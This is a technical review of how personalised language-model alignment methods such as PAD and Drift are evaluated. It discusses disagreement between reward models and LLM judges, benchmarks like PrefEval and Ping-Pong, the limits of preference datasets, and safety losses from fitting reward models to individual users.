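The researchers behind *PAD* graded the same outputs with reward models and with GPT-4, so their results show how far the two kinds of grader agree. Like ARGS, PAD scores the base model's ten most likely next tokens and writes the one with the highest total. Its score for each token is

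log p(token | text so far) + w · (u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + …)

The f values describe features of the token in its context, and the u values measure how much the user wants each feature. If the user's preference changes, only the u values change.

Both sets of values come from a personalised reward model built on Llama-3-8B. The features compare the token probabilities of a trained copy of that model with those of the original. A small extra layer turns a written preference, such as a request for a humorous response, into the u values. The researchers first held the u values fixed while the model learned the features, then froze the features and trained the extra layer. They used about 225,000 examples, most of them labelled for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. As with ARGS, they chose the value of w that gave the best average reward on validation data, which was 1.

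PAD roughly doubled generation time and memory use. Best-of-N with ten samples took about five times as long as PAD and raised the humour score only from −0.92 to −0.78, while PAD raised it to 0.82. The base model probably wrote few jokes for Best-of-N to choose from.

### Where PAD's two graders disagree

The main tests used P-Soups prompts and 1,000 prompts from the HelpSteer2 validation set. The P-Soups prompts come from Jang and colleagues' earlier work on a method called Personalized Soups, and are a filtered version of the Koala set of chat requests. Answers could have at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. That is too short to show whether users who want thorough answers would get them, but it also limits how much a method can gain by writing at length.

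The table gives results on the P-Soups prompts. Each cell in the middle columns holds the reward score for that attribute, followed by the method's win rate against the base model, as judged by GPT-4. MORLHF retrains the model by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards. Personalized Soups trains several models and merges their weights.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average reward | Average GPT-4 win rate |
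|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | 0.32 | |
| MORLHF | 0.91, 14% | 0.84, 4% | 0.28, 82% | 0.68 | 33% |
| Personalized Soups | −0.72, 72% | 0.73, 92% | −0.30, 80% | −0.09 | 81% |
| Preference in the prompt | 0.82, 70% | 0.87, 90% | −0.79, 74% | 0.30 | 78% |
| PAD, one attribute at a time | 1.31, 74% | 1.03, 92% | 1.50, 88% | 1.28 | 84% |
| PAD, all three at once | 0.96, 63% | 0.85, 87% | 0.75, 83% | 0.85 | 78% |

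PAD had the highest average reward and the highest average win rate, but the two measures ranked its rivals very differently. MORLHF more than doubled the base model's average reward but lost two-thirds of its comparisons. Personalized Soups had a lower average reward than the base model but won 81 per cent of its comparisons. Across the eleven rows for rival methods, the rank correlation between average reward and average win rate is about −0.5, or −0.3 after correcting one average that doesn't match its components. There is no sign of a positive relationship, though eleven rows are too few to establish a negative one.

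Part of the conflict comes from averaging rewards that have different scales. The humour score varies far more than the others and accounts for about 84 per cent of PAD's gain in average reward. All of MORLHF's gain came from humour, and GPT-4's verdicts also showed an improvement in humour.

Other disagreements between the reward model and GPT-4 can't be explained that way. MORLHF's harmlessness score was almost the same as the base model's, yet GPT-4 preferred its answers on harmlessness only 4 per cent of the time. Personalized Soups' helpfulness score fell by 1.78 points, yet it won 72 per cent of the comparisons on helpfulness. *PAD* concludes that the reward model can occasionally be unreliable. GPT-4 could equally be wrong, and the study had no human raters, so it can't show which was.

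GPT-4's verdicts may not reflect how well an answer fits the user's preferences. The sample prompt in the PAD paper lists harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail as criteria, but does not mention humour or the user's preference. In one published case, the user wanted a helpful, harmless and humorous answer about self-sufficient living spaces. Neither answer contained a joke, and GPT-4 picked PAD's because it was more practical. In another, the user wanted "preliminary, concise, and factual" advice about Okinawa, and GPT-4 favoured PAD's answer partly for its extra detail. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such verdicts were.

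On the HelpSteer2 prompts, PAD won 80 per cent of comparisons when it was set to optimise one attribute at a time and 69 per cent when it was set to optimise all three. With all three, it won only 43 per cent on helpfulness, so GPT-4 judged these answers less helpful than the base model's.

### PAD on new attributes and new base models

The researchers also tested PAD on attributes they describe as unseen in training. Each user wanted answers that were either expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual, which gives eight combinations. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's, and on all eight combinations PAD had a higher win rate than preference prompting and MetaAligner, a method that rewrites finished answers.

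These attributes may not have been entirely new. The training data included labels for verbosity, complexity and correctness, which overlap with being concise, expert and factual. The paper's example training prompt calls for an "expert and comprehensive" answer. A theorem in the paper bounds the loss on a new preference by a multiple of the distance between its u values and the nearest learned ones, so the guarantee is weak for a preference unlike any in training.

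PAD also steered four other base models without retraining its reward model.

| Base model | Average reward, before → after | Average GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it | 0.61 → 0.96 | 79% |
| Mistral-7b-SFT | 0.53 → 1.20 | 75% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.97 → 0.96 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8b-it | 1.21 → 1.45 | 85% |

The method clearly changes the output of other models, but the graders again give conflicting results on whether it improves Llama-2's. Llama-2's humour score fell from 1.38 to 1.08, which cancelled the gains on the other two attributes, yet GPT-4 still chose the steered answers on humour 56 per cent of the time.

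### PrefEval

Later tests of decoding-time methods often use benchmarks with more specific instructions for the judge. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these, PrefEval, which tests whether a model remembers and follows what a user has told it. It pairs 1,000 preferences with questions for which a generic answer would probably be wrong. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

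Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items in all. The user may state it outright, reveal it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mention it in passing during a conversation of four to eight turns about something else. The researchers can then insert up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question.

The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet in the original study, checks separately whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a false one, and helps the user. An answer passes if it is helpful and doesn't violate the preference. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand and found errors in 5 per cent. They also made a multiple-choice version that needs no judge, in which one of four options fits the preference. Its results correlated at 0.73 with those for written answers.

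The models of the time did badly. With ten unrelated turns before a question about restaurants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each passed 7 per cent of the time. A simple context-based method, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preference, raised Claude's rate to 45 per cent and Gemini's to 91 per cent. After 300 turns the reminder no longer helped either model, though OpenAI's o1-preview still passed 98 per cent of the time with it. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 67 per cent with no extra turns to 8.5 per cent with ten.

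PrefEval scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and scored the "implicit choice" items only as multiple-choice questions, while the original study also had models write full answers to them.

### Multifaceted Bench and Ping-Pong

Multifaceted Bench covers a wider range of preferences. To build it, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, took 315 requests from five existing benchmarks and used a language model to help write three system messages for each. A system message is an instruction placed before the user's request, and these combine preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Each item has its own reference answer and scoring rubric. After human annotators checked the items, 921 remained.

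GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged three rounds of scoring. Their model, Janus 7B, scored 4.17, against 3.93 for a similar model with ordinary training and 4.35 for GPT-4-Turbo itself. Best-of-64 with a reward model trained on the same kind of data raised one version of Janus from 4.14 to 4.28. GPT-4-Turbo had written the answers that Janus learned from, so any bias towards its own style could have inflated the scores. Human raters still broadly supported the result, rating Janus as good as or better than GPT-4 in 66.4 per cent of comparisons.

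A more serious difficulty is that a high score on this benchmark reflects general writing ability as well as attention to the user's preferences. When Lee and colleagues removed the system messages, which described those preferences, the scores of Janus and GPT-4-Turbo fell only slightly, while those of weaker models fell much more.

*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) tests role-play over several turns. In its final version, one model plays a character, a second plays the user, and two judges score every turn from 1 to 5 for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. The judges must explain their scores with quotations before giving them. The first model sees only the character description, and the second sees only the situation, such as an attempt to convince the character that it is a bot. Eight characters and eight situations make 64 conversations.

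Gusev compared the judges' scores with ratings from five people. For English conversations, the average of the scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human rating, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for the two judges separately. The correlation was higher for entertainment (0.65) than for staying in character (0.46), though staying in character is closer to following a stated preference. The correlation for fluency was only 0.25, possibly because the raters were not native English speakers and most models already wrote fluent English.

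Zhang and colleagues ran REAR on all three benchmarks and reported gains on each. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play the user in Ping-Pong to save money, so their Ping-Pong scores are not comparable with the original ones.

### Length, order and general polish

Judges tend to favour long answers, and correcting for this can reverse a ranking. Janus writes longer answers than most of its rivals. The table shows the win rates Lee and colleagues report for it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests. The length-controlled figure estimates how often the judge would choose each model if length had no effect.

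| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Janus 7B | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (January 2024 version) | 14.1% | 22.7% |

Janus easily beats GPT-4 before scores are corrected for length, but loses to it afterwards. Ping-Pong uses a cruder length correction, which lowers the score of any model whose typical message is longer than the overall median. This correction moved Claude 3 Opus from first place to fourth in English. Opus wrote messages about two and a half times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took first place.

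Corrections for length suit tests of general quality better than tests of personal taste. If a user asked for a detailed answer, the method may be right to produce a longer one, and removing the effect of length would hide that success. But a judge biased towards length will overrate methods that steer towards detail and underrate those that steer towards brevity.

The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. The sample prompt in *PAD* instructs GPT-4 to ignore the order, but it may still influence the result. It is safer to run every comparison in both orders and average the verdicts. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes a version of this method for longer lists. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had to identify which of four annotators a generated explanation imitated. Rotating the four candidates changed its accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points, enough to create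 or erase many of the differences papers report between methods.

The effect of general polish on a judge's scores is harder to remove. In *APM* (2026), gpt-oss-120b graded how well answers suited a user, although the models writing them knew nothing about that user. The larger of two Qwen models still scored 16 to 30 per cent higher than the smaller one. Telling a model to write as if it knew the user well also raised its scores. A decoding method could therefore seem to personalise answers when it has only made them better written or more familiar in tone.

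*APM* proposes having the judge score one principle at a time, with simulated users equally likely to want it or its opposite. Suppose the principle is humour and an answer scores s out of 10 for it. A user who wants humour gives the method s points, and a user who dislikes humour gives it 11 − s. If the method writes the same answer for both, its average is

(s + (11 − s)) / 2 = 5.5

whatever the value of s. A judge that always overrates humour can't lift this average, so only a method that adapts to the user can score above 5.5. The test works for attributes with a clear opposite. It would be little use for harmlessness, which hardly any user wants reversed.

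Adding judges, like combining reward models, helps only if they make different mistakes. The Ping-Pong pair did better than either judge alone. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels in 47.9 and 50.4 per cent of cases on two measures, about the same as the best single judge (48.1 and 50.3 per cent). A small model tuned on preference data did better, with 50.5 and 55.8 per cent. Since the labels allowed ties, random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

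### Cost, repeatability and explicit criteria

Despite these faults, judges are useful because they cost much less than human annotators. Running all of Ping-Pong costs less than $3 per model. Gusev's five annotators each worked about four hours per language at $15 an hour, which comes to roughly $300 per language for about 250 samples. At that price, few researchers could afford to have people regrade every setting of a decoding method.

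Judges can also be very consistent. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a test in which gpt-6-luna compared answers on behalf of invented personas, four times per prompt. All four choices agreed on 73 to 79 per cent of prompts. When the researchers split the choices into halves and averaged over many prompts, the two sets of scores had a reliability of 0.99. Repeating the test would therefore give nearly the same result, but a real person matching the persona might choose differently.

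Different judges agree less well with each other. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges given the same persona agreed on 78 per cent of comparisons. That sounds high, but much of it could be luck. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.39, which implies that chance alone would produce roughly 64 per cent agreement.

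Moderate agreement between judges may be enough for a conclusion about averages, but a claim about one user's favourite answer would be much less secure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three judges checked whether answers agreed with the user inappropriately. One flagged 42.1 per cent of answers and another 30.6 per cent. Agreement between judges on which answer in a pair was more agreeable was also limited, with kappa ranging from 0.29 to 0.41. All three nevertheless rated people's preferred answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset.

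Explicit criteria help model judges agree with people. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two human annotators used the same guidelines to rate how badly an assistant had misused stored preferences. Their agreement reached 0.87 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The guidelines defined what counted as an error, so the raters didn't have to guess what a stranger would like.

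### Agreement with one user and with an average rater

Researchers often validate a judge by comparing its choices with those of several people who read the user's profile. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students chose the more personalised and useful of two answers. The judge agreed with the majority choice 90.14 per cent of the time. The students were not the users, so this figure measures how often the judge agrees with other outsiders.

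An average can also be far more stable than the opinions that went into it. In *Puda* (2026), eight people rated how well personalised suggestions matched a user's preferences. The reliability of a single rater was 0.47, and that of the eight-person average was 0.88. A standard formula links the two. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.47 and k = 8, this gives 0.88. Averaging removes careless errors, but also genuine differences in taste. The judge's correlation with even the stable average was only 0.53.

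*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language-model judge with each of six annotators. On whether a model had narrowed its suggestions too much, the judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 71 to 97 per cent. A single average would have hidden this spread, though some of it is chance because each figure comes from only 34 items.

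A stricter test compares the judge's verdicts with the choices of the user it is meant to represent. In 2024, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a persona and two options. It picked the user's choice in 72.8 per cent of cases on PRISM, the collection of real choices between chatbot answers, and in 63.5 per cent on OpinionQA, which uses answers to opinion surveys. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On a set of Reddit posts it reached 94.6 per cent, but there one option matched a fact in the persona.

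The persona may have had little effect on the PRISM result. GPT-4's overall accuracy, calculated from Dong and colleagues' counts, was 72.7 per cent both when they gave it the full profile and when they gave it only the least important feature of each profile. GPT-4 was probably picking the answer that most people would like. On OpinionQA, where no answer is generally better, the full profile raised accuracy from about 59 to 63 per cent.

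On 300 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of three crowd workers who read the same profiles was right 63.3 per cent of the time. The profiles seem to have contained too little information for either to do much better.

A judge's reported certainty can help identify some of the easier cases. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right about 90 per cent of the time when it reported high certainty, but it did so in only 120 of 991 comparisons. A test restricted to those cases would leave out most of the comparisons, including the ones where personalisation is hardest.

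Stronger models and more information have not solved the problem. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users reported which parts of personalised research reports they liked and disliked. Four language-model judges tried to predict these reactions. They had the same papers and other context as the users, definitions of what to look for, and six worked examples. None did better than always guessing the more common reaction. The test was deliberately hard, because it paired each disliked output with a liked one in a very similar style. A judge choosing between two good answers for one person faces much the same task.

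## Predicting choices that people have already made

Preference datasets record choices people have already made, so researchers can use them to test a new method without asking anyone to judge new text. They hold back some of a user's preference pairs, fit the method to the rest, and measure how often it gives the user's preferred response the higher score in the held-back pairs. This share is called the ranking accuracy, and random guessing would give 50 per cent.

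Suppose a user has chosen between two responses 50 times. A method learns from 40 of these choices, then scores both responses in each of the other ten pairs. In one pair the preferred response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.4, which counts as correct. In another the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, which counts as an error. If the method ranks seven of the ten pairs correctly, its ranking accuracy is 70 per cent. A gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. Ten pairs is also a very small sample, so a method with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would get five or fewer right about 15 per cent of the time.

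### Who made the choices

In several of the standard datasets, the "user" is a group of people or a piece of software. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowd workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80 per cent of the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used hired labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, usually with one labeller per pair.

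In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4, not people, scored four answers to each prompt. A reward model trained only on those scores agreed with people's choices 66.8 per cent of the time on average across four sets of human preferences. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and researchers can turn the ratings of two answers into a preference pair.

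*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does link choices to individuals. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 and asked each for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected the person's values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at a time. These later replies are more alike than the opening ones, and participants rated them more similarly, so choices between them are probably harder to predict.

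Participants also said what they wanted from a chatbot, but their answers did not closely match the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the self-descriptions and stated preferences of PRISM users, it predicted their choices only about 57 per cent of the time. In 2024, Dong, Hu and Collier had reported 72.8 per cent for GPT-4 on PRISM. The gap may come from differences in the pairs of replies each team used.

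Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built simulated users out of ten reward models. Each user has ten weights, and the user's score for a response is

w₁ · R₁ + w₂ · R₂ + … + w₁₀ · R₁₀

where the R values are the reward models' scores. These users choose among eight answers from strong models to each of 10,402 prompts. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the users closely resemble people. Their aim was varied preferences, and for about half the prompts no single answer won a majority of the simulated users.

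Kim and colleagues built the last dataset, Perspective. They took ten written personas from Lee and colleagues' Multifacet data and had GPT-4-turbo score answers as each persona would.

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs per user | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Not recorded by person | Open-ended chat, provoking harmful replies |
| Summarize from Human Feedback | Hired labellers | Thousands for the busiest | Summarising Reddit posts |
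| *UltraFeedback* | GPT-4, without a persona | No users | General instructions |
| *HelpSteer2* | Annotators, through ratings | Not recorded by person | General requests |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | 19.5 on average | Chat, personal values, controversial subjects |
| PersonalLLM | Mixtures of ten reward models | 9,402 | Open-ended requests |
| Perspective | GPT-4 playing ten personas | About 7,645 | Questions suited to each persona |

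Three of the datasets have thousands of pairs per user. In the summary dataset, the labellers followed the researchers' instructions about quality, and in the other two the users are not people. PRISM is the only dataset that records real people's own tastes, and it has the fewest pairs per person.

### How Drift learns what a user likes

Drift, Kim and colleagues' decoding-time method, is an attempt to work with so little data. It treats a user's taste as a weighted sum of about forty attributes, such as concise, formal, empathetic or old-fashioned. To measure an attribute, it gives a small language model two different instructions. One is neutral ("You are an AI assistant.") and the other names the attribute ("You are an empathetic AI assistant."). The reward of response y to prompt x for attribute i is

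rᵢ(x, y) = log p(y | x, instruction with attribute i) − log p(y | x, neutral instruction)

A response counts as empathetic if the empathetic instruction makes it more probable. This removes the need to train a model for each attribute.

For every pair in the user's record, Drift subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's reward. Let dᵢ be the sum of these differences for attribute i. Drift chooses the weights v that make v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … as large as possible, on condition that their squares add up to 1. The solution is

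vᵢ = dᵢ / √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

If d is 12 for "concise", −9 for "old-fashioned" and zero for everything else, the weights are 0.8 and −0.6. A new choice only changes the sums, so Drift can update a user's weights without retraining.

Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the Bradley-Terry model, but the two are equivalent only for a single pair. Drift's sum counts every gap in full, so one extreme pair can outweigh several ordinary ones, whereas under Bradley-Terry widening an already large gap adds almost nothing. The rule also ignores overlap between attributes. If "energetic" and "exclamatory" reward the same responses, both receive weight and the steering counts that preference twice. The rule's simplicity seems to help when data are scarce. On one PRISM user's choices, a logistic regression that labelled each response as good or bad was less accurate and much less stable than Drift's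 rule.

For writing, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, and adjusts the large model's logits at every token:

new logit = large model's logit + (1/β) · Σ vᵢ · (small model's logit with attribute i − small model's logit with neutral instruction)

Kim and colleagues set β to 0.5, which doubles the adjustment. If "concise" has a weight of 0.8 and the concise instruction raises the small model's logit for a token by 0.5, the token's logit in the large model rises by 0.8. This slightly more than doubles its odds against a token that the steering doesn't affect. The weights stay the same for every topic, although a user's preferences may vary by topic.

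The adjustment also spreads the large model's next-token probability more widely, raising the distribution's average entropy from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend combining Drift with top-k or nucleus sampling.

### Drift on held-out choices

Kim and colleagues compared Drift with ordinary reward models trained on the same user's choices. They built the reward models on Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, which were also Drift's small models.

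On Perspective, Kim and colleagues varied the number of training pairs from 10 to 500. The ordinary reward models stayed below 60 per cent accuracy with fewer than 500 pairs. Drift did better with 50 pairs than a reward model did with 500. It improved sharply up to 100 pairs and then levelled off, although its results kept getting more consistent. A much larger reward model, trained on all of a persona's thousands of pairs, exceeded 85 per cent. Drift's advantage is therefore that it learns from few examples, and Kim and colleagues accept that ordinary training may overtake it when a user has supplied plenty of data.

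On PRISM, ordinary reward models trained on 10 to 40 pairs predicted users' choices little better than guessing, while Drift could still predict them from 40 pairs. Kim and colleagues report about 70 per cent accuracy from 50 examples and illustrate it with a single PRISM user.

Drift's accuracy fell when the researchers replaced its 40 attributes with the five that *HelpSteer2* covers (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). Using five of Drift's own attributes, selected for the user, gave significantly better results than using the *HelpSteer2* five. Cutting Drift's list from 40 to 10 reduced accuracy only slightly, though a little more on PRISM than on Perspective. This suggests that real people's tastes are harder to summarise than those of GPT-4's personas.

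The PRISM evidence is thin. It comes from six users, whom Kim and colleagues chose for their unusually long records of about 50 pairs each. Training uses 40 of those pairs, which leaves only about ten per user for testing. Even with all six users combined, an accuracy of 70 per cent on some 60 pairs has a sampling error of about six points. People who rate that many replies may also differ from the typical participant, who has fewer than half as many pairs.

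The weights are at least easy to inspect. One of the six users used chatbots only for learning languages. Drift's largest positive weight for this user was on "concise", at 1.46, and its most negative weights were on "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb", at about −1.1 to −1.2. Kim and colleagues suggest that such features would hinder a language learner. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after seeing the weights.

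### Drift's writing and the missing user

Kim and colleagues could not ask the PRISM participants about Drift's new text, and they could not build a reliable substitute for their judgments. About 50 pairs are too few to train an accurate reward model for one person, and a judge given the person's profile might apply different standards from the person's own. They therefore measured the quality of generated text only on Perspective, where the persona that GPT-4 used to label the data can also be used to grade new answers. For PRISM, they published three examples. In one, the user had preferred a reply about the American Civil War that acknowledged differences of opinion. Drift's reply offered to discuss the Union's or the Confederacy's point of view, which Kim and colleagues judged a good match.

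The table shows win rates against the unsteered Llama-8B after each method had learned from 100 pairs. The "gold" reward model is the large one trained on all of a persona's pairs. DPA retrains the model to follow weights on the *HelpSteer2* attributes.

| Method | Retrains the large model | Win rate, gold reward model | Win rate, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 48% | 45% |
| DPO | Yes | 53% | 52% |
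| DPA | Yes | 55% | 56% |
| ARGS | No | 51% | 50% |
| Best-of-10 | No | 53% | 54% |
| Drift | No | 61% | 63% |

The results with Gemma-9B were almost identical. ARGS and Best-of-10 had little chance of doing well, because the reward models they followed were trained on only 100 pairs and barely beat guessing. The comparison doesn't show how much of Drift's gain comes from its steering method and how much from its better estimate of the user's taste. Running Best-of-10 with Drift's weights as the scorer would have separated the two.

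In the preprint, Kim and colleagues claim that Drift significantly outperforms RLHF methods. In the abstract of the version they published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, they describe its performance as only comparable to that of RLHF methods.

The 61 per cent is an indirect measure of what a real person would prefer. A written persona stands in for the person, and GPT-4 scores existing answers based on its interpretation of that persona. The gold reward model is trained to imitate those scores, then grades answers generated by Drift, which differ from its training examples. The GPT judge doesn't use the gold reward model but still relies on GPT's interpretation of the persona. The close agreement between the two columns is therefore weak evidence that a person would agree with the scores.

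A rough calculation shows how errors build up along the chain. Suppose GPT-4, given a description of a real person, picks that person's choice 72.8 per cent of the time, and the gold reward model picks GPT-4's choice 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the reward model matches the person when both are right or both are wrong:

0.728 × 0.85 + 0.272 × 0.15 ≈ 0.66

Using the 57 per cent that Kim and colleagues measured on PRISM gives 55 per cent. Neither figure includes any further loss from applying the reward model to new text.

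### Disagreement limits what personalisation can gain

If all users prefer the same response, a method that learns each user's taste cannot predict their choices better than one that learns what most people like. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (EMNLP 2025), Dong, Hu and colleagues measured how much this limits the possible gains from personalization. They compared eight ways of predicting choices on three datasets, using the 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B.

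The tests used three datasets. The Reddit summaries data came from the five labellers who contributed the most labels. In PersonalLLM, eight reward models served as the users. P-Soups has synthetic users with opposing preferences for expertise, informativeness or style. The accuracies below are for the largest training samples.

| | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM | P-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any user disagreed | 49% | 87% | 100% |
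| Pairs on which at least 30% of users opposed the majority | 27% | 16% | 98% |
| How often each user sided with the majority | 81–87% | 33–93% | 51–59% |
| Accuracy of one reward model for everyone | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Accuracy of a separate reward model for each user | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a shared model with a part for each user | 68% | 88% | 86% |
| Accuracy with three similar past choices in the prompt | 49% | 51% | 48% |

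The shared model comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). It learns common preferences from everyone's choices, and it also learns a small set of numbers for each user. It beat the single model for everyone by 37 points on P-Soups, but by only four on the summaries.

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between how well a general model predicts a user and how consistent the user is. They estimate that people repeat their own choices no more than about 90 per cent of the time, whereas synthetic users are perfectly consistent. On the summaries, the majority view matches each labeller 81 to 87 per cent of the time, so perfect personalisation could add at most about nine percentage points. The trained models were much less accurate than the majority view, so a better general model of summary quality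 would have helped more than any knowledge of the individual labellers.

Stiennon and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Their labellers agreed with one another on 72 per cent of comparisons. That rate would result if every pair of summaries split the labellers 83 to 17 (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), and always predicting the popular choice would then be right 83 per cent of the time. If instead the labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, predicting the popular choice would be right only 72 per cent of the time. The best possible general scorer must therefore be right between 72 and 83 per cent of the time.

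Some disagreement comes from misreading rather than taste. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Discussion may create conformity, but it also exposes misreadings, which a method gains nothing by learning. Agreement was lower in other projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers choosing one of four summaries agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time and with hired labellers 46 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25 per cent. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowd workers on about 63 per cent of pairs of chat replies.

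How much personalization can help depends on the kind of task. In PersonalLLM, simulated users disagreed more on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". P-Soups was built to produce disagreement, so large gains on it show what a method can do under ideal conditions but don't predict the method's value in ordinary chat.

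Averages also hide how much a method's accuracy varies between users. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The single reward model predicted this user's choices correctly 35 per cent of the time, so reversing its predictions would have been more accurate. The user's own reward model reached 71 per cent. The shared model, which had the best average, reached only 57 per cent.

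Only one of the eight approaches, putting past choices in the prompt, involved no preference training, and it failed on all three datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The result is weak evidence about current models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no personalisation technique is best in general, because the choice depends on the available data, the computing budget and how much personalisation the developer needs.

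### Effects on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether fitting a reward model to users' tastes makes it less accurate in other respects. They took a reward model that already scored well on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They trained it further on each dataset, then tested it on RewardBench again.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
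|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit summaries, one model for everyone | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries, one model per user | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM, one model for everyone | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, one model per user | 88% | 83% |
| P-Soups, one model for everyone | 70% | 58% |
| P-Soups, one model per user | 82% | 77% |

They call these losses a "personalization tax" and warn that personalisation can reduce safety and reasoning accuracy by up to 20 per cent. The warning is justified for the training data, but their figures don't show that personalisation causes the losses. On all three datasets, the single model trained on everyone's choices lost more than the separate models for each user. On P-Soups it lost 22 points on safety, compared with 10 for the separate models. A shared model that also received each user's ID did no better than the single model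 on safety or reasoning for PersonalLLM and P-Soups. But it predicted users' choices only about as well as the single model, so it had hardly adapted to them. Training on contradictory choices may have done more harm than adapting to individual tastes, since a single model can't satisfy users who want opposite things.

These figures measure how well a reward model ranks responses, not what a language model writes under its guidance. The base model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests still influences the output. But a reward model that has become worse at recognising unsafe answers will sometimes score them above refusals, and a high weight on the reward could then lead the language model to produce them.

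### Choices about other texts

All of these accuracies were measured on responses that the tested method did not write. Held-out pairs usually come from the same models and people as the training pairs, whereas steering produces different responses by design.

Bai and colleagues found an example of how a good reward model can fail on unfamiliar text. People had written two answers to a request for help understanding US presidential elections. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with false details. The reward model, which had been trained only on machine-written replies, strongly preferred the false explanation.

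Accuracy also fell when both replies in a pair had high scores. This is a particular problem for decoding-time alignment because Best-of-N and guided decoding look for high-scoring text, where the scorer ranks replies least accurately. Average ranking accuracy on ordinary pairs will therefore probably overstate how well the scorer chooses among candidates in actual use.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of task. Bai and colleagues' reward models trained mainly to recognise helpful replies did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa. Even a difference in format may matter. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so participants never chose between long answers. Some of Drift's published replies to PRISM participants' questions are long numbered lists, and preferences between short replies may not carry over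 to these.

Simulated users avoid part of the problem, because a formula can score any new text. Zollo and colleagues used such scores to test in-context learning with Llama3-8B. Showing the model examples of a user's favourite answers raised the scores of its own answers, but so did showing it the user's least favourite answers labelled as favourites. All the examples came from stronger models, so the small model could improve by copying their general quality without learning anything about the user.

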